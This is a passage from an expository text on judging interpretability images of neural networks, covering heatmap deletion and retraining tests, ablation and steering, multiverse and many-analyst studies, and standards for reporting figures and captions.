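The third row is the hardest to interpret. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, so they gave little sign of the fault. The other methods gave different maps, but the maps of two sound networks trained separately might differ as much. Someone inspecting a single network also has no sound version to compare it with.

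Finding an unknown cue is harder than confirming a suspected one. To confirm a suspicion, an inspector can choose an image that contains the tag, make a heatmap for the class associated with it, and look at the spot where the tag is. Without a suspicion, the inspector may never see the tag. If it appears in 2 per cent of images and the inspector looks at 20 chosen at random, there is a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent chance that none contains it. If one does, the inspector still has to notice the tag among the other highlighted areas and realise that it shouldn't matter. A blurred background is even harder to notice because it has no outline.

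Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants about possible spurious cues. Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influential training images, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. The table gives the median answers.

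| What participants saw | Faulty, not told of cues | Faulty, told of cues | Sound, not told of cues | Sound, told of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps lowered the median for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so these participants had become less confident in it without rejecting it. Only participants who had TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected it, and TCAV can test only for a concept that somebody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations when the cue is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective. Even so, information about a cue is of little use to an inspector who can't recognise the cue in the picture.

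### Deleting what a heatmap highlights

Researchers can test heatmaps of ordinary networks by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly. They can also delete the lowest-scoring pixels first, and the output should then stay high for as long as possible. Schwenke and Atzmueller prefer this order when several parts of an input contain the same information, because deleting one of them may have little effect even if the network was using it.

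Deletion also creates images unlike any in the training data, and these can disrupt a network's output whichever pixels are missing. Suppose that greying out the highlighted tenth of a photograph lowers the score for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.3, but greying out a random tenth lowers it to 0.4. Most of the fall would then be little evidence that the heatmap marks the pixels the network relies on, because random deletion produces it too.

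In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. But a new network that they trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it had been trained on.

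They proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. The lower it is, the better the heatmap method scores.

On three large collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. SmoothGrad also failed to beat random choice, but two of its variants did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other uses their variance.

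### What retraining gets wrong

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is different from the network the heatmaps explain. Zhou and colleagues describe a network that uses only one of two equally informative inputs. If a faithful heatmap highlights that input and the researchers delete it, a new network can learn to use the other and be just as accurate. The faithful heatmap would then fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test several levels of deletion to see whether accuracy drops once all the redundant inputs are gone.

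The deleted area can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the deleted pixels leave a hole on the same side. A network retrained on these pictures can infer the answer from the hole, and its high accuracy then counts against the heatmap. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted that the positions of missing pixels provide an extra cue.

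In Rong and colleagues' notation, *C* is the class, *M* is the shape of the hole and *x*′ is the altered photograph. *I* is the amount of information that one gives about another, and a vertical bar means "once this is known":

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. If the hole is visible in the altered photograph, the last term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

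Rong and colleagues therefore fill the hole with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, so that its shape is hard to detect. They found that this also made retraining unnecessary, which saved up to 99 per cent of the computation. They call the method ROAD, for "remove and debias".

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that both tests still favour blurry heatmaps. They blurred heatmaps with a standard filter that used neither the network nor the photograph, so by a theorem of information theory the blurring couldn't add information about the network. It still lowered average accuracy after deletion in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, which both tests count as a better score.

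Blurring might improve a heatmap by averaging out noise, but that can't explain the results of a simpler experiment in which Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph without using any heatmap. The retrained network's accuracy was 71 per cent when the deleted half consisted of scattered random pixels and 28 per cent when it was a single random rectangle. ROAR therefore strongly rewards deleting a solid block, even one chosen without reference to a network. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, which may explain part of those methods' success. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth the heatmaps are alongside the scores, but don't advise abandoning either test.

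Despite these problems, simple deletion remains common. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) divides each image into 196 patches and sets them to zero one at a time, first from lowest score to highest, then from highest to lowest. It plots the network's performance against the number of deleted patches and subtracts the area under the second curve from the area under the first. For its own method on ImageNet, this gives 0.548 − 0.165 ≈ 0.38. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares deletion in order of score with deletion in random order, which shows roughly how much damage any deletion would do. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new input without the supposed cause and compares the result with that of deleting the same number of things at random.

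A comparison with randomly removed patches is better than none, but removing scattered patches does less damage than removing a solid block of the same area. A fairer comparison for photographs would remove a region of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent, so a caption that reads only "more faithful" doesn't identify the measure.

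### Switching units off and steering them

To test a picture of a unit or feature, researchers can change its activation. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Steering adds to a feature instead:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

where *h* is the list of activations in a layer, *d* is the feature's direction and α is the strength. Activation patching, described earlier, is a related method.

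If ablating a unit makes the network worse at recognising dogs in photographs, either the network was relying on the unit for those photographs or the replacement value disrupted something else. Zero is an ordinary activation for a unit in InceptionV1. But if a unit's activation is always between 5 and 7, replacing it with zero would give later layers an input they never normally receive, and the average would be a safer replacement. Measuring classes that the unit should not affect also helps. If ablating 4b:409 lowered the scores for dogs and chairs equally, that would suggest general damage.

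Even a fall limited to dogs wouldn't prove that the unit detects dogs' heads, because a fur detector could have the same effect. Photographs of hairless dogs would help distinguish the two hypotheses.

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction in the expected way, but not that the network normally uses that direction, especially if α is much larger than anything ordinary inputs produce. Steering with random directions of the same length provides a useful comparison. If many of them also change the answer, the network may simply be easy to disrupt. Steering can also work for one task and fail for another, as happened when Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French".

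An ablation that lacks the expected effect is harder to interpret because the network may have a backup. In this example with invented figures, unit A supports the right answer, and unit B supports it only when A is inactive.

| Units ablated | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

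Unit A normally supplies all 5 points of the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 1 because unit B then makes up the other 4. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that A matters little and that B doesn't matter at all. Ablating A while holding B at its normal value of 0 would show A's full contribution.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) studied how the language model GPT-2 small chooses the right name to finish a sentence. When the researchers switched off the attention heads that normally copy the name, other heads took over much of the copying.

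Ablating A still shows how well the network would do without A, but it is a poor guide to what A did in the original run, which is usually what a picture of A is supposed to explain. Researchers can look for backups by ablating units in groups, but 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two units.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often test heatmaps by checking whether they highlight the areas that doctors consider diseased. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists' markings. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small areas and complicated shapes. This may reflect the method more than the networks, because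 Grad-CAM's coarse blocks can't trace a small or intricate outline even when the network relies on that exact area.

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a network to recognise a group of muscle diseases in MRI scans. They had 1,371 scans, but a senior radiologist had marked the diseased areas on only five. Seven radiologists also marked these five scans, commented on the heatmaps, and rated their satisfaction and trust. The network classified scans accurately, but its heatmaps weren't anatomically specific enough and had limited clinical use.

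Five scans are too few to estimate how often the heatmaps fail. The researchers also tested the method on breast ultrasound images, which all came with markings, and took good results there as a reason to trust it on the MRI scans. This is weak evidence, because a network trained on different images may rely on different things.

A faithful heatmap shows what the network used, which may not be the area a radiologist marks as diseased, so neither comparison measures faithfulness. The table gives the four possible cases.

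| | Heatmap highlights the disease | Heatmap highlights a hospital tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Network uses the disease** | Faithful, and radiologists agree | Unfaithful, and radiologists object |
| **Network uses the tag** | Unfaithful, but radiologists agree | Faithful, but radiologists object |

The most dangerous case is at the bottom left, where a misleading heatmap reassures doctors about a faulty network. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this mistake confirmation bias, in which people accept a heatmap because it highlights what they would have looked at. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement with experts alone. The radiologists' objections are still useful, but they don't distinguish between the two cases on the right.

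An experiment on the scans can test which heatmap better reflects what the network uses. If removing the tag changes the diagnosis but replacing the diseased area with healthy-looking tissue doesn't, the network probably relies on the tag, and the heatmap that the radiologists rejected would be the more faithful one.

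## Reporting the choices behind an image

An analyst using integrated gradients to explain one photograph might reasonably consider three baselines, two treatments of sign, three clipping levels and four colour scales. These options give 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 possible pictures of the same input, and the published figure usually contains one of them. Other methods, crops or photographs would add more.

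The 72 pictures come from three arrays of scores, one for each baseline, because the other choices affect only how the scores appear. A reader who had the arrays could redraw all 72 pictures in minutes. But the reader couldn't tell how many pictures the analyst looked at before choosing one, and choosing the most convincing one weakens the evidence, just as printing the best of 20 heatmaps does.

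Brain-imaging researchers can analyze the same data in far more ways. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, identified ten steps at which published analyses differ and listed two to four options for each. He analyzed the data from one experiment with all 6,912 combinations, then applied five kinds of threshold to each result, producing 34,560 brain maps.

### Running every defensible combination

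In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of choices they consider defensible and report how many of the results support the claim. Suppose the claim is that the dog in a photograph has a higher average score than the background. Software can check this from the scores, so the colour scale doesn't matter, which leaves 18 combinations. The table gives invented results, and each cell shows at how many of the three clipping levels the claim holds.

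| Baseline | Sign kept | Sign dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Blurred | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Training photographs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The claim holds in 15 of the 18 combinations, or 83 per cent, but it fails every time the analyst uses training photographs as the baseline and keeps the sign of the scores. With that baseline, the dog may have strong negative scores, which look like support once the analyst drops the sign. A breakdown by choice is therefore more informative than the percentage.

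The percentage also depends on what people count as defensible. Adding a grey baseline that supported the claim all six times would raise it to 88 per cent. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, stress that a multiverse analysis assumes every version is suitable and can't separate correct versions from incorrect ones.

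Nor is 83 per cent the probability that the claim is true, because all 18 results come from one network and one photograph. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues developed ways to combine results that are correlated because they share the same data. If *K* results each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*.

If 18 results are independent and have equal variance, the variance of their average is about 0.06 times that of a single result. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 0.81, so averaging all 18 is only slightly better than having one. Some methods give less weight to analyses that nearly duplicate one another.

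### Many analysts with the same data

A multiverse analysis contains only the combinations its designers thought of. In a many-analyst study, independent teams receive the same data and question, and each decides how to answer it. In the best-known example from brain imaging, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams scans of 108 people making decisions involving risk, with a preprocessed version for any team that wanted it. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions.

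Williams reported in *Research Teams Reach Different Results From Same Brain-Scan Data* that no two teams analysed the brain scans in the same way. *The Failure of Blobology*, an opinion article, reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7 per cent on some questions to 84.3 per cent on another. The teams largely agreed at those two extremes but disagreed a lot on most of the questions.

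Taylor and colleagues argue that people remember only half of this result. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also compared the maps before thresholding, and found a large group of teams whose maps were strongly correlated. Two teams with nearly the same map could therefore give opposite answers if their values fell on opposite sides of a cut-off. Researchers comparing heatmaps would also need to compare the arrays, as well as the conclusions, to tell this kind of disagreement from a deeper one.

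Other fields have similar results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes a study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another study, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policies. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* concludes from this study that researchers' results can differ widely whatever their expertise. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, are more hopeful, tracing part of the variability to three pitfalls and suggesting how to avoid them.

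It isn't clear that anyone has run a many-analyst study of interpretability images. In the closest work, Bansal and colleagues varied heatmap settings themselves, and Krishna and colleagues asked people to choose between existing explanations. A direct study could give 30 teams the weights of InceptionV1 and ask them whether unit 4e:55 responds to V shapes. Each team would submit an answer, one figure and a list of its settings.

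Language models could make such a study much cheaper. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* replaces the human teams with AI analysts that differ in their underlying model and prompt wording. The paper warns that cheap analyses also make selective reporting easier. AI analysts may have similar habits because they were trained similarly, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent people.

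### How stable interpretations are

In their 2025 stability study, Gan and colleagues varied the data instead of the analyst's settings. They tested 14 ways of ranking inputs by importance, including integrated gradients, occlusion and guided backpropagation. They report using 25 datasets in the whole study, all tabular. They randomly split each dataset into training and test sets, trained a model, ranked the inputs, and repeated this 100 times.

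One of their measures of stability is the average overlap of two rankings:

overlap = (1/*k*) Σ |*A*_d ∩ *B*_d| / *d*, for *d* from 1 to *k*

where *A*_d and *B*_d are the top *d* inputs in each ranking. If one ranking begins "age, income, debt" and another "income, age, postcode", the shares in common are 0, 1 and 2/3, and the overlap is 0.56.

Overlap was generally low. On one set of DNA-sequencing data, a method that shuffles each input in turn scored over 0.9 when applied to a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, while every other method scored below 0.3. Different methods also gave different rankings on the same data. Accuracy and stability were significantly linked on only two datasets, and on one of these the link arose because the neural networks did badly on both.

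Gan and colleagues also tested nine ways of reducing data to fewer dimensions, including t-SNE and UMAP. When they added a little random noise to the data, most points did not keep a consistent set of neighbours. Someone who publishes a map of features could repeat this test and print the result beside the map.

The interpretation methods are not the only reason the overlaps are low. Each split produces a new model that may rely on different inputs, so two different rankings may each be faithful to its own model. To measure the effect of analyst choices alone, researchers have to keep the network fixed and change only the settings.

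### Rules from biology journals

Cell biologists had to deal with easily altered images long before interpretability researchers did. Rossner and Yamada (2004) point out in *What's in a picture?* that adjusting an image in a darkroom took effort and skill, but software made it simple and tempting. They warn that inappropriate changes can count as scientific misconduct.

Rossner was then editor of the Journal of Cell Biology, whose rules let authors change the brightness or contrast of a whole image. They could also make some other corrections, such as adjusting pixels within a certain range of colours, if they gave the details. They could not alter selected parts of an image, for example by brightening one cell or removing a blemish. Christeller's removal of dust from his 1927 plates would have broken this rule, even though he disclosed it.

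Rossner estimated that about a fifth of accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that the authors needed to remake, nearly always because of an innocent mistake. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Focus on*, the journal withdraws its acceptance if four editors agree that manipulation calls a paper's conclusions into question, and it doesn't investigate intent. The UK Research Integrity Office's *Spotlight* notes that many other editors and publishers have adopted similar standards.

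Later guidance also covers figures that are honest but unclear. *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* (Schmied, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) divides its advice on microscope images into minimal, recommended and ideal levels. At the minimal level, authors must make the image files behind their figures available. The paper strongly discourages offering files only "upon request", because that has worked badly.

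| Rule for microscope images | Does it carry over to network images? |
|---|---|
| Adjust the whole image, never a selected part | Yes |
| Treat images that readers will compare in the same way | Yes |
| Add a colour bar with absolute values | Yes, with the name of the output that the scores explain |
| Crop only if the meaning stays the same | Yes, but the analyst may have to test this on the network |
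| Add a scale bar for physical size | No, though a frame around the receptive field has a similar purpose |
| Keep and release the original image | Only partly, because there is no picture until someone chooses a method and its settings |

The second rule is easy to break by accident. *Reproducible image handling and analysis* shows how adjusting each image's contrast individually can treat images unevenly. Scaling each heatmap separately has the same effect.

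The last rule shows the main weakness of this guidance for networks. Biology's rules restrict later changes to an original image, but changing a heatmap's baseline recalculates every pixel by a fixed formula and involves no retouching. An analyst could therefore follow every rule in the table and still choose freely among the 72 pictures.

### Practices for network images

Network images therefore need additional safeguards, beginning with how the analyst selects the inputs or units. The analyst can state a rule in advance, such as "the first 12 photographs in a shuffled list", which takes almost no effort to follow. But a random sample can miss rare behaviour, so the analyst can also print hand-picked examples in a separate row, labelled as hand-picked.

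Analysts can also fix the baseline, the clipping level and any threshold before they look at the images they will publish. They need other photographs to test settings on, and may have to start again if the settings they chose work badly. In medicine, registering a plan works partly because the patients' results don't exist yet. Because the network already exists, a dated plan can't prove that nobody ran the analysis privately first. The plan is more convincing if someone else supplies the photographs after its date, though choosing a baseline early doesn't make it suitable.

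In blind labelling, people describe pictures without knowing which come from the trained network and which from a null network. Two people who each label 100 real pictures and 100 null ones, at two minutes a picture, need more than 13 hours in total. The null pictures may also look different enough for people to recognise them. And blinding doesn't prevent a shared mistake, such as both people seeing cats where the unit detects V shapes.

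A shared colour scale can leave weak maps almost black, and one extreme map can set the scale for all the others. Printing separately scaled copies underneath solves this but takes more space.

Failures should appear in the figure itself, even though they take up space and make it less impressive. Someone has to define what counts as a failure before seeing the results. Taylor and colleagues describe how readers misunderstood the dead-salmon study, whose only figure showed the uncorrected result. The corrected result, which showed no activity, appeared only in the text, and many readers concluded that brain scans are unreliable.

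Releasing the scores takes little storage, since a map of 224 × 224 scores takes up about 0.2 megabytes and 1,000 maps about 200. Readers who also have the code and weights can try another baseline. If a company releases the scores but won't release the weights, readers can redraw its maps but can't recalculate them. Taylor and colleagues add that sharing data doesn't make up for an uninformative figure, because relying on readers to download the data and draw their own figures isn't effective.

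Some researchers publish images of every unit online, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did for the channels of GoogLeNet. Readers can then check whether the units shown in a paper are typical. This requires computing and hosting, and nobody can look at everything. Viewing the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL for five seconds each would take about 427 hours. Readers who search such a collection for striking examples can mislead themselves, just as an analyst can.

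### Declaring the task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more general standard for reporting. Researchers should first declare the task, which has three parts: the questions that the explanation should answer about the network, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error over the questions *q*:

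*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer to *q* implied by *e*)

A researcher could test a heatmap by greying out various regions of the image and measuring how far the output falls each time. The sum of a region's scores would be the predicted fall, and *D* would be the absolute difference between the predicted and measured falls. The figures here are invented.

| Region greyed out | Actual fall in output | Fall implied by heatmap | Error |
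|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Collar | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average error is 1, but someone who asked only about the grass would report an error of 0. According to the paper, its framework can't stop researchers from choosing a task that suits their favourite explanation, but it does require them to state the task, so that readers can see what they left out.

Researchers should also report uncertainty, for example as the range of errors over different seeds, datasets and settings. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. For unit 4e:55, that would have meant listing both "cats and cars" and "V shapes" as candidates until new photographs showed which fit better.

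Researchers should then test the result against explicit nulls, such as networks with random weights. The outputs of random networks may be on a different scale, which would make raw errors hard to compare, so for heatmaps the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. Some nulls, such as randomly rotating the activations in one layer, need no retraining and at most one run of the network. Finally, the paper recommends stating the scope of the claim, including whether it is causal or only descriptive.

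This list is demanding, but the paper doesn't require every author to write out the mathematics. Authors should be able to state their questions, explanations and error measure if asked, and they should always report the nulls, the uncertainty and the scope in print.

### The cost to exploratory work

One objection is that such rules would slow the work that produces new ideas. Cammarata came up with the V-shape reading of 4e:55 within seconds of looking again at a familiar grid. He could not have planned that, and having to register a hypothesis first would only have got in his way. *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses* calls exploration unavoidable in young fields where researchers don't yet know most of the right answers. The paper describes the balance between exploration and rigour as a central question for brain imaging.

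*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* avoids the conflict by exempting exploratory work. That seems right, but exploratory pictures often end up in papers, where readers take them as evidence. The analyst can prevent this with one line in the caption, such as "Exploratory: chosen from about 400 pictures."

People may also not follow the rules. *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications* examined 580 papers from leading biology journals for basics such as scale bars and explanations of colours. All the image figures met every criterion in 16 per cent of the physiology papers, 12 per cent of the cell biology papers and 2 per cent of the plant science papers. Publishing good advice is evidently not enough. Editors who check figures before publication, as those at the Journal of Cell Biology do, are more likely to change what authors print.

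### One caption, written twice

A typical caption for a heatmap might read:

> **Figure 3.** Integrated gradients reveals that the network recognises labradors by their faces.

The version below includes what a reader needs to judge the claim. All the numbers are invented.

> **Figure 3.** Integrated gradients for InceptionV1's "labrador retriever" score, before conversion to a probability. The 12 photographs are a random sample of the 50 test photographs with that label. Each appears uncropped beside its map. The baseline is a black image, which scores 1.2; the photographs score 9.8 to 17.5. Each map uses 200 steps and adds up to within 1 per cent of the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. We summed the colour channels and kept the signs. All maps share one scale from −0.02 (blue) through 0 (white) to 0.02 (orange), which clips the strongest 1 per cent of pixels.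 We fixed these settings beforehand on other photographs.
>
> In 9 of the 12 maps, the head has a higher average value than the rest of the picture; the bottom row shows the three where it doesn't. The count is 8 with a blurred baseline and 7 with training photographs as the baseline. In 20 networks with random weights, it ranged from 2 to 6. Greying out the head lowered the network's score by 5.1 on average, compared with 1.9 for an area of the same shape elsewhere. These results suggest that the network uses something in the head region, but they don't show whether it uses the face or its fur. Scores, code and maps for all 50 photographs are online.
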